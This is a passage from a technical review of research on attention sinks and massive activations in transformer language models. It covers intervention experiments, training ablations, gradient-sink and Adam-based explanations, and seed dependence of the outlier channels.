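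The theorem is correct, but "compression" suggests more than the theorem proves. One very long row guarantees low entropy even if the other 999 tokens vary as much as before. The next block also receives normalised vectors, which all have the same length before the gains are applied, so the first token no longer dominates there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues link the valley to the finding that simple classifiers work best on vectors from the middle layers. That finding could have a different cause, since the low entropy comes mainly from one token.

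The theorem also does not cover attention, and the measured link with sinks is weaker than the link with entropy. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the BOS vector had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads one layer later. During the training of Pythia models, long BOS vectors, low entropy and sinks were all present by about step 1,000. The previous checkpoint examined was step 1, so these data cannot show which came first.

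### Removing massive activations from finished models

To test for causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the BOS token at the layers where massive activations form. In LLaMA3-8B, the BOS vector is normally at least a hundred times as long as those of other tokens, but after the removal it stayed within about twice their length. The share of heads with a sink fell from between 85 and 100 per cent to zero throughout the network, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations form in more than one stage. Removing one stage only partly reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it.

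This is the strongest evidence that sinks in a trained model depend on the output of early feed-forward blocks. It is weaker evidence that they depend on massive activations specifically, because the intervention deletes the block's entire output for the BOS token, which may contain other signals that mark the token as first. In LLaMA3-8B, the deletion was in the first layer, whereas Oh and colleagues locate that model's massive activations in the second.

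In another, more specific test in Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues capped the massive value at a series of limits and left the rest of the vector unchanged. Lower limits generally led to fewer sinks, but the effect on sinks was less predictable than the effect on entropy. The researchers also acknowledge that in some models sinks persisted after the compression disappeared.

Sinks also vary when massive activations do not. In Pythia-410M, the large values arise at the same layer on every input, but the sinks in the middle layers are much stronger on some prompts than on others. This fits the account of queries and keys, since the attention a fixed key receives still depends on how well the queries match it.

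Studies disagree about OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed sinks at the BOS token, mainly in the middle layers, and suggest that the models still use massive activations there as a constant bias. Qiu and colleagues found neither sinks nor massive activations on the tokens of their texts. One possible explanation is that the two studies began their texts differently.

### Adjusting the gating channel

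Mao and colleagues used a finer intervention in LLaMA3.2-1B. They ran the model on ten sentences and changed one number, the value in the gating channel (894) of the first token's input to the step-up block. They then measured the next layer's sink score, which is the average share of attention the first token receives.

| Value in channel 894 | Sink score | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 0.89 | present |
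| 8.81 (unmodified average) | 0.89 | present |
| 0 | about 0.89 | size not reported |
| −2.5 | about 0.89 | size not reported |
| −7.5 | about 0.46 | size not reported |
| −25 | about 0.46 | absent |

The sharp drop between −2.5 and −7.5, which occurred at about the same point in all ten sentences, is good evidence that the step-up block's output affects the sink. The normalisation account also predicts the flat stretch above −2.5. By the quadratic formula, raising the channel from 8.81 to 25 should make the block's output about eight times larger, but once a few channels dominate the vector, further growth hardly changes the key.

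The sink keeps its full strength at zero, where the supposed trigger is gone, and this is harder to interpret. Other channels may still trigger the block, so that it still produces massive activations, or the sink may not need massive activations. Measuring the block's output at zero would distinguish these explanations.

About half the sink score remains at −25, where massive activations are absent. Evenly spread attention alone would not produce this, because it would give the first token an average share below 0.46 in any text longer than five tokens. Something else must therefore draw attention to the first token. It could be moderately large values that no longer count as massive, or an unrelated property of the token. The measurement covers only one layer of one small model, so the remaining sink might be weaker or stronger in later layers.

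### Sinks with much smaller activations

Experiments on finished models show what their weights rely on, but only training new models can show whether a model could have learned to form sinks in another way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, each with one part of the design changed. Their sink ratio counts a head if any token in the first half of the text, not only the first token, passes the usual threshold of 0.3.

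Three of their models test whether sinks need massive activations. Each changes the normalisation that is supposed to connect the two.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block:

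h_next = h + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(h))).

If the gains are 1, each block can add at most √4,096, or 64, to any channel, so a single step-up block can't write a value in the thousands. Reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks. The largest activation fell by a factor of about seven, but the sink ratio hardly changed.

The query-key variant keeps the normalisation of each block's output but normalises the input only for queries and keys. Its largest activation is only 92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this as confirmation that massive activations form mainly to influence queries and keys. A simpler possibility is that training tends to keep values small because, without normalisation on the other paths, a huge value would pass at full size into the rest of the computation and could disrupt it.

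Neither sandwich model fully separates sinks from the proposed mechanism. The key depends on whether a few channels dominate the token's vector, rather than on their absolute size. If the other 4,095 channels had magnitude 1, a channel of magnitude 520 would account for 98.5 per cent of the vector's squared length, and one of magnitude 92 would still account for 67 per cent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report the largest activation but not the typical one, so these models could still produce a nearly fixed key through normalisation.

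DynamicTanh avoids this problem because it squashes each channel separately, so the normalisation step in the causal claim cannot happen, whatever the ratio between the channels. Yet the DynamicTanh model has the highest sink ratio of the four. Sun, Canziani and colleagues inspected its attention patterns and found that it still uses the first token as the sink. They attribute this to "alternative strategies", which they do not identify. This is the best evidence that a model can learn attention sinks without relying on massive activations.

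The sink ratio also doesn't rise consistently with the size of the largest activation when the feed-forward block changes. The model with only attention blocks has a largest activation of 637 and a sink ratio of 73.9 per cent, while the model with GeLU blocks has a largest activation of 3,369 and a sink ratio of 69.3 per cent. These results don't rule out the possibility that massive activations cause sinks but their size stops mattering once a few channels dominate.

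Other methods also reduce large values without removing sinks. V-scale, which Chen and Yao describe in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, does so by weakening the gradient that passes through the value vectors. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot study of Block Attention Residuals, which replace the plain running sum of block outputs. They reduced the average largest value from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention on the sink rose from 0.183 to 0.202. The pilot adds only modest support, because the largest values were small from the start and the method limits magnitude by design.

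### The effect of head size

Reducing the size of the attention heads tests the reverse, whether massive activations depend on attention. The feed-forward blocks and the normalisation stay the same, so any change in the largest activation must come from the change in attention.

| Number of heads | Head dimension | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
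| 32 | 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 32 | 128 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 512 | 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 8 | 128 | 10.4 | 37.1% | 1,253 |
| 16 | 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |

With 32 heads of dimension 8, sinks almost disappear and the largest activation falls to 291. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks are lost because heads this small have too little room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others. Reserving one direction for the sink takes up an eighth of the space in a head of dimension 8, but less than a hundredth in a head of dimension 128.

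Using 32 small heads also makes the attention blocks sixteen times smaller in total, which worsens the model. The model with 512 heads of dimension 8 has attention blocks of the same total size as the baseline's, yet its sink ratio is still only 11.0 per cent, so small heads do limit sinks. Its largest activation is 1,205, about a third of the baseline's but four times that of the model with 32 small heads. Much of the fall to 291 therefore came from the loss of total attention capacity.

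Two models in the table have almost the same largest activation but very different sink ratios. The model with 512 heads of dimension 8 has a largest activation of 1,205 and a sink ratio of 11.0 per cent. The model with 8 heads of dimension 128 has a largest activation of 1,253 and a sink ratio of 37.1 per cent, more than three times the share of sink heads. This supports the idea that a spike token is a possible sink, and that each head's queries and keys determine whether that head uses it as one.

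### Massive activations with few sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model that had large activations but few sinks by changing which positions in the text counted towards the training loss. Massive activations are therefore not sufficient to cause attention sinks.

| Positions included in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
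| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Shortening the text from 4,096 to 256 tokens had little effect on the sinks, but leaving out the early positions reduced the sink ratio to 13.0 per cent or less, while the largest activation grew as much as tenfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. They found that sink heads otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and suggest that such a head puts its spare weight on the first token to avoid spreading it over distant ones. They do not explain why the activations grow so large.

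The experiment is less decisive than it looks from the table, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts for all models. A model trained only on positions from 1,024 onwards was never trained to predict at positions 1 to 64, so its attention there may be a poor guide to its attention at the positions it was trained on. The low ratio could mean that the model has few sinks, or only that it does not use them in the opening tokens. Measuring how much later positions attend to the first token would settle this.

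Turning off weight decay gives a smaller contrast but avoids this difficulty, because the model is still trained on every position. The largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 33.8 per cent, so beyond a certain size, larger activations do not bring more sinks.

### Two ways to limit mixing

Ordinary models nearly always have both attention sinks and massive activations, which is puzzling if the two can occur separately. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens.

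The earlier formula for a head's output, a · v_s + (1 − a) · v̄, shows how this could work. A large weight a on the sink shrinks the second term, which carries information from ordinary tokens. But it also enlarges the first term, which contains the sink's value vector v_s, so the head would copy the sink token's content to every token that attends to it. A massive activation can prevent this because normalisation then shrinks the sink token's other channels to almost nothing, which leaves v_s nearly the same on every text. Training can then bring v_s close to zero by adjusting only the value weights for a few channels.

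Massive activations would thus support a sink in two ways, by making its key predictable and its value harmless. If the effect on the value matters more, any other method of keeping v_s small should allow sinks to form without massive activations. In the ICML paper, removing the sink token's value vector did restore attention sinks, even with massive activations entirely suppressed. Gu and colleagues' models with a learned key and a value fixed at zero also fit this prediction, since they had strong sinks at that key and no massive activations.

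The theory also helps explain why gates have different effects. The ICML paper lists gates among the changes that remove massive activations but largely preserve sinks. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments, however, gates that responded to the current representation, with one per channel or per head, greatly reduced both. The difference may come from the gate's position. A gate on the value vectors can shrink the sink's value, but it acts on the token that supplies the value, so it can't turn a head down for one receiving token and up for another. That would still require a sink. A gate on the head's output can do it directly if it responds to the receiving token. The pilot study of new attention mechanisms cites an experiment in which a gate on the values cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received 0.297 of the attention.

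The evidence that sinks limit mixing is suggestive. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a sentence, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how this affected the other tokens' vectors in Gemma-7B. The effect was much larger when they left out the BOS token, which is that model's usual sink. But input without a BOS token was rare or absent in training, as the steep rise in perplexity in other Gemma models shows. This could account for some of the larger effect.

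### How the results fit together

The experiments on already trained models and on models trained from scratch conflict less than they seem to. In a standard pre-norm model, the query and key weights were trained alongside a spike token whose normalised vector hardly changes. Removing that vector after training deprives the sink heads of the key they learned to match, and the fixed weights cannot adapt. A model trained from scratch without such a vector can learn to use some other property of the first token. Sinks in standard pretrained models therefore depend on massive activations, although a model can learn sinks without them.

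When a trained model processes text, the step-up block writes the massive activations first, and the sinks form in later layers. During training, however, sinks may contribute to the development of massive activations. Chen and Yao argue that a sink collects gradient from all the tokens that attend to it, and that this concentration leads to massive activations. The smaller activations in models with small heads also suggest that attention influences activation size, though they do not show that it does so through gradients.

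The DynamicTanh model has attention sinks without using large values to create a fixed key, and the sandwich models have them with values of 92 and 520. This weakens one possible argument that massive activations are a special kind, which is that only they can produce sinks and so they have a function no other activation has. The next experiment should identify what produces the sinks in the DynamicTanh model. If moderately large channels at the first token produce them, then activations across a range of sizes can serve this function. If the sinks depend on something unrelated to size, such as the first token's isolation from other tokens, then massive activations are only one of several ways to produce them.

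## What in training produces them

A freshly initialised network has no massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* shows that they develop during training in the Pythia models. They might develop because they do something useful, or as a side effect of how the optimiser updates the weights.

An explanation has to cover both why a spike token's vector is far longer than other tokens' vectors and why nearly all of that length lies in a few channels. The leading account of the length involves gradients, and the leading account of why it is concentrated in a few channels involves Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers.

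### Gradients that collect at the sink

Chen, Lin and Yao argue that every attention sink has a counterpart in the backward pass, which they call a gradient sink. A head's output at position t is the sum of a_tj · v_j over the visible tokens j. Write δ_t for the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the value vector of token s through this head is

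∇_{v_s} L = Σ_{t≥s} a_ts · δ_t.

Attention weights scale the gradients passed back to value vectors. Suppose a sink receives half the attention from each of 2,000 tokens. If the tokens' gradients are all equal, the gradient at the sink's value vector is 1,000 times as large as a single token's. If they are equally large but point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the gradient at the sink is typically only about 22 times as large.

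Chen, Lin and Yao prove a bound that covers the cases in between. They assume that δ_t has the same mean, μ, at every position, and show that the expected squared length of the sum is at least M_s² · ‖μ‖², where M_s is the total attention that token s receives. This guarantees a strong concentration only if ‖μ‖ is well above zero, so the measurements are more convincing than the bound.

They measured the concentration by taking the gradient at the first token's normalised attention input and dividing its length by the average length for the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained and in released ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The gradients for the released models were computed on new text after training, so they may differ from the gradients that shaped those models. Most of the excess came through the value vectors, and some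 came through the keys. None came through the first token's query, which cannot affect the output because that token always attends to itself with a weight of 1.

A longer vector can offset this concentration, because the gradient passing back through normalisation is inversely proportional to the token's rms. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median ratio was 40.3, so with equal gains the first token would need an rms about 40 times that of its neighbours to bring the bound on its gradient down to theirs. If the neighbours' rms is 1 and one of the model's 1,024 channels supplies all the extra length, that channel must hold about 1,290, well within the usual range of massive activations.

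The gradients inside each layer are consistent with this. Attention blocks amplified the gradient most at the first token, and the normalisation before them also compressed it most there. Most layers therefore left the gradient in the residual stream about the same size. Feed-forward blocks amplified the first token's gradient much less.

The account has a gap, however. Gradient descent lowers the loss, not the gradients, and nothing in the derivation explains why training should lengthen a vector in order to damp its gradient. One possible answer involves no purpose at all. RMSNorm gives the same output whatever the length of its input, so the gradient p that returns through it is at right angles to the token's vector x. A step at right angles always makes a vector longer:

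‖x − ηp‖² = ‖x‖² + η²‖p‖²,

where η is the step size. Large gradients would lengthen the sink's vector quickly, and the growth would slow as the longer vector weakened them. The outcome would look like regulation even if the model gained nothing from it. This is only a sketch, because training adjusts weights rather than activations.

### Weakening the gradient but keeping the sink

If sink gradients cause massive activations, weakening those gradients in some other way should shrink the activations and leave the sinks in place. Chen, Lin and Yao designed V-scale to test this. It multiplies each value vector v by r / (r + C), where r is the squared length of v and C is a learned constant for each head. V-scale acts mainly on sink tokens, because their value vectors are unusually short. It does not modify queries or keys, so it does not directly change the attention weights.

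V-scale multiplies the gradient passing back through it by r / (r + C) in directions perpendicular to v, and by (r² + 3Cr) / (r + C)² along v. When r is a hundredth of C, 1 to 3 per cent of the gradient gets through. When r is ten times C, 91 to 107 per cent gets through, so the gradient for tokens with long value vectors is almost the same as it would be without V-scale.

V-scale also shrinks the values themselves, which could affect the activations without involving gradients. Chen, Lin and Yao therefore trained a control model that used the original values in the forward pass and applied V-scale's factors only to the gradients.

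In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale cut the gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks stayed strong and even grew slightly stronger in several layers, but the first token's vector and the feed-forward outputs at that token became clearly smaller. The control model showed a similar fall in activations and kept substantial sinks. In a one-billion-parameter model, V-scale left perplexity on WikiText almost unchanged (22.83 with it and 22.84 without it).

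The control is the best evidence so far about what causes massive activations during training. It does not directly alter the forward computation, so the smaller activations must come from the change to the gradients. This also explains why a learned key with a value of zero prevented massive activations in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Attention went to that key instead of the first token, so no token collected the gradients.

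The control cannot tell us whether massive activations form because damping gradients helps or because large gradients simply push the relevant weights further, since weaker gradients would produce smaller activations in both cases. Researchers could separate these explanations by multiplying the gradient returning through RMSNorm by the token's rms, so that a longer vector no longer damped it. Massive activations should then shrink if they form only because damping helps, but grow even larger if large gradients merely drive them up.

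The gradient account gives spike tokens a specific cause, which supports the view that they have a separate origin. But that cause varies by degree, since a token that attracts moderate attention should receive a moderate gradient. The account also cannot explain why the length is concentrated in so few channels, because the damping depends on the length of the whole vector. Multiplying all 1,024 channels by 40 would weaken the gradient as much as putting 1,290 in one of them.

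### Adam and the choice of channels

The architecture gives little reason for large values to line up with single channels. Rotating every vector in the residual stream and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged, as long as RMSNorm had no separate gain for each channel. According to McClendon and colleagues, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes of the alignment and attributed it to the Adam optimizer.

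Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.0001 at every step, while another's gradient alternates between 1 and −1. The first weight's ratio is 1, so Adam moves it by the full learning rate each time. The second weight's gradients average out to nearly zero, so it hardly moves. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would instead move the second weight back and forth in steps 10,000 times as large as the first weight's.

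Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Kaul and colleagues built a variant called OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still rescales gradients, but its coordinates no longer match the channels of the residual stream.

They tested OrthoAdam together with softmax-1, Miller's variant of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator. The table shows results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The second column gives how often the first token received the most attention, over all queries and heads.

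| Change | First token most attended | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 7,018 | 1,015 | 141.5 |
| Softmax-1 | 2.4% | 1,134 | 968 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 4,285 | 433 | 20.2 |
| Both | 1.9% | 318 | 262 | 7.3 |

Perplexity stayed between 22.7 and 23.1. Softmax-1 cut the first token's largest activation from 6.9 times that of the other tokens to 1.2 times, but barely affected the other tokens. OrthoAdam had the largest effect on the channels that were large at every token. The large values at the first token therefore seem to depend mainly on attention, and the outlier dimensions mainly on the optimiser, which supports treating them as two phenomena.

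Kaul and colleagues go further and call the attention sinks and the outliers unrelated. Their own results from a Llama-style model of the same size do not support this, because OrthoAdam reduced the outliers only when softmax-1 had removed the sinks. With OrthoAdam alone, the largest activation was 4,686 at the first token and 1,629 elsewhere, almost the same as with Adam (4,623 and 1,627). Softmax-1 alone lowered these values to 1,340 and 1,229, and adding OrthoAdam lowered them further, to 161 and 157.

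Kaul and colleagues also compared optimisers in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. All five models in the table used softmax-1 and a version of RMSNorm with one gain for the whole vector. The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others, because SGD learns more slowly.

| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
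| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

Unlike SGD, RMSProp and Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately. SGD with momentum reached the lowest perplexity with almost no outliers, so a model of this size can predict text well without them. But softmax-1 had already removed the sinks from all five models, so the comparison tests outlier dimensions and cannot show whether SGD would prevent massive activations in a model with ordinary softmax.

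The single gain also matters. With a separate gain for each channel, as in most language models, OrthoAdam produced a kurtosis of 380.9, higher than Adam's 230.4. It is therefore too strong to call Adam the primary cause. Separate gains and a channel-by-channel optimiser both act on each channel separately, and in these small models either one seems to be enough to produce outliers.

These models were small and briefly trained, but the approach has also worked in a much longer run. McClendon and colleagues report that Park, Lee and others (2025) replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring particular coordinates. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and the usual outliers did not appear.

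The optimiser account favours a continuum among channels, because Adam applies the same rule to every weight. It also suggests that the alignment of large values with single channels is accidental. If the model needed that alignment to work well, preventing it should have raised perplexity, but it did not.

### The shape of the growth

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* tracked the max-to-median ratio in 188 layers of nine Pythia models and described its course in every layer with one formula:

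f(t) = A · e^(−κx) · log x + K, with x = τt + t₀,

where t is the training step and the other five letters are constants fitted separately for each layer. The fit is close, with a mean R² of 0.984, where 1 would be perfect. The average by model ranges from 0.931 at 14 million parameters to 0.996 at 1.4 billion.

The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly and then more slowly, and the exponential eventually makes it fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives x · log x = 1/κ, so the curve has a single peak if κ is positive and keeps rising if κ is zero. The first few layers and the last one or two typically peak within about 60,000 steps. The middle layers of the larger models, where the ratio is highest, do not peak during training.

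Smooth growth is slightly more consistent with a continuum than with a mechanism that switches on during training. The evidence is weak, though, because a separate mechanism could also strengthen gradually. A formula with five free constants can fit many smooth curves, and the study does not derive its formula.

### The balance between growth and weight decay

McClendon and colleagues looked for the forces behind the growth. Their models, like most language models, use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Let w be all the weights that write to a given channel, u the gradient after Adam's rescaling, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. One update is

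w ← w − η(u + λw).

The term λw shrinks the weights by the same fraction at every step. The term u lengthens w if it points against w. To compare the two, McClendon and colleagues define a maintaining force,

G = −⟨w, u⟩ / ‖w‖²,

where ⟨w, u⟩ is the dot product. The weights grow while G exceeds λ, shrink when it is smaller, and reach their peak when the two are equal.

To predict the height of the peak, they assume that the channel's magnitude m is proportional to the length of w, and that the push along w varies as m^q for some exponent q. Decay removes an amount proportional to λm. At the peak the two amounts match, so m^q is proportional to λm, and

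m_peak ∝ λ^(−1/(1−q)).

They estimated the exponent by training the 51-million-parameter model with four values of weight decay λ between 0.05 and 0.4. Peak magnitude varied roughly as λ^(−1/2), with estimates of the exponent between −0.51 and −0.57, so quadrupling the decay cut the peak to slightly under half. Stronger decay also made the peak come earlier.

An exponent of −1/2 means q is −1. Doubling a channel's magnitude then halves the push and doubles the amount it loses to decay, so its growth has a limit. Four runs of one small model are weak evidence for a scaling law, but another measurement is consistent with it. If the push falls as 1/m, the weights should grow with the square root of time, and the length of w did so before the peak.

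Neither result shows that training has a use for the large values. Suppose that Adam's updates have a fixed length s and are on average at right angles to w. Each update then adds about η²s² to the squared length of w, a term that the balance equation leaves out, while decay removes 2ηλ‖w‖². The length at first grows with the square root of time and then settles at

‖w‖ = s · √(η / 2λ),

which also varies as λ^(−1/2). Updates with no steady direction would therefore produce both of the observed laws.

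Measurements suggest that the large channels receive a steady push. McClendon and colleagues estimated this force, G, in Pythia-410m at three checkpoints between steps 16,000 and 48,000. After Adam's rescaling, G exceeded the model's weight decay of 0.01 for the large channels and was close to zero for random ones. Without the rescaling, G was only about 0.0001 for the large channels, a hundredth of the amount needed to offset weight decay.

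The most natural reading is that larger values in these channels lower the loss very slightly but very consistently, and that Adam turns the resulting small gradients into full-sized steps, so the loss sets the direction of growth but most of its strength comes from the optimiser. The estimate is rough because it approximates Adam's running averages with 200 batches of new text, on which even a channel that later survived could have a negative force.

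The balance equation cannot explain the gap that opens late in training. When q is −1, smaller channels get a larger push relative to their size, so channels under the same conditions would converge on one magnitude. McClendon and colleagues apply the equation only to the rise and peak of the massive activation, and do not treat the value of q as a law for all channels.

The equation does not explain the decline either. At a weight decay of 0.1, the length of w rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the massive activation was shrinking. The activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, for reasons that McClendon and colleagues could not identify. Weight decay must still contribute to the decline, because when they resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, the median magnitude kept rising without decay. With decay, it fell by 11 per cent at a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent on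 the normal schedule.

That experiment gives clearer evidence of a cause for the typical channel than for the largest, because at a constant learning rate the massive activation levelled off instead of falling. But it supports the continuum view to the extent that one training setting controls the scale of all channels.

### Training settings in a larger model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the settings of their 7-billion-parameter model one at a time. In the table, β₂ controls how far back Adam's average of squared gradients reaches. At the baseline value of 0.95, the average covers roughly the last 20 steps, and at 0.999 roughly the last 1,000.

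| Setting changed | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate divided by 4 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate divided by 2 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate doubled | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate multiplied by 4 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| No decay of the learning rate | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
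| β₂ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| β₂ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |

The balance account predicts the larger activation seen without weight decay. With λ at zero, the formula sets no limit on the peak, so 12,275 may only be the size the activation had reached when training stopped. The model without decay also predicted text slightly worse, which counts against the idea that training enlarges these values because the model needs them that large.

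The largest activation has no simple relation to the other settings. It rises and then falls as the learning rate increases, and it is larger at the baseline's β₂ than at either of the other two values. Each figure comes from a single run, and some settings also produce a worse model. But among the models whose perplexity is within 0.3 of the baseline's, the largest activation still ranges from 2,723 to 12,275.

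The gradient account is compatible with this range but does not explain it. As McClendon and colleagues point out, the bound gives a size large enough to damp the gradient and does not penalize larger values. A network could therefore need large values at the sink without needing any particular size. If so, the training recipe mostly determines the exact magnitude.

### Different channels in each run

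The random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices, also affects which channels develop massive activations. McClendon and colleagues compared models that differed only in the seed.

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels at the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
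| 51-million-parameter model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

The three Pythia-410m models have no dominant channels in common, as would be expected if each model's channels were a random selection from its 1,024. The two small models share channel 399. Random selection from 512 channels would produce an overlap about 2 per cent of the time, so this may be a coincidence, or something common to both runs may have made that channel more likely to become dominant. The number of dominant channels, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink also varied with the seed.

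Within a training run, the leading channels settle early. In Pythia-410m, they settled by about step 4,000. In the small model, the leading channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, and it remained 207 from about step 5,000.

The leading channels also seem to partly compensate for the loss of any one of them. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410m, zeroing one of the three lowered the average attention on the first token by between 0.004 and 0.015. Zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

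McClendon and colleagues conclude that any of many channels can carry massive activations. They add that if the current channels were suppressed, the sink would form again on different ones, and they say that the seed experiments confirm this. Those experiments show only that the channels differ between separate training runs. They do not show that a trained model would switch channels, and in the earlier zeroing test, the same channel grew back.

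The channels that develop massive activations depend on the random seed, which rules out any explanation that ties these activations to particular channels of the architecture. Seed dependence fits easily with a continuous distribution, in which a small early lead determines which channel becomes extreme. But it doesn't refute a separate mechanism, which could be distinct even if chance determines which channel it uses.

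### A divided residual stream

Vemula's June 2026 experiment tests one possible purpose of massive activations, which is to make up for the lack of a protected store in the residual stream. Vemula divided the stream to provide such a store, and an outlier still formed in it.

Blocks in the divided model read mainly from an erasable workspace, and a gate copies part of the workspace's contents into the store. The design becomes an ordinary transformer at certain gate settings, so the comparison between the two is fairly well controlled.

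Vemula averaged each channel's magnitude over all tokens and divided the largest average by the median. A second measure, concentration, is the leading channel's magnitude at the first token divided by its average over all tokens. The table shows the models with 290 million parameters.

| Model and location | Largest channel divided by median | Concentration on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
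| Standard model with query-key normalisation | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Divided model, workspace | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Divided model, protected store | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected store with a stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The sparsity penalty discourages writes to the store. Making the penalty six times stronger left the outlier about as large but concentrated it further on the first token. The same channel had the largest activation in 96 per cent of layers, up from 58 per cent. Vemula takes this as further evidence that the model is rebuilding a feature it relies on.

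The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. In the standard model, the leading channel is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so by this measure it is an outlier dimension and not a massive activation. Even a concentration of 4.69 is small compared with LLaMA2-7B, where the massive channels have ordinary values at nearly every token except the first. Vemula trained each model with only one seed, and the 290-million-parameter models had a worse perplexity (about 56) than the 160-million-parameter models (41).

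Another possibility is that the store's outlier was copied from the workspace. Channel 22 is the leading channel in both, and the learned map from the workspace to the store starts training as an exact copy. A large value in the workspace would therefore pass into the store unless training changed the map to remove it. A large value at the first token in a store channel that is unremarkable in the workspace would be better evidence that the outlier was rebuilt.
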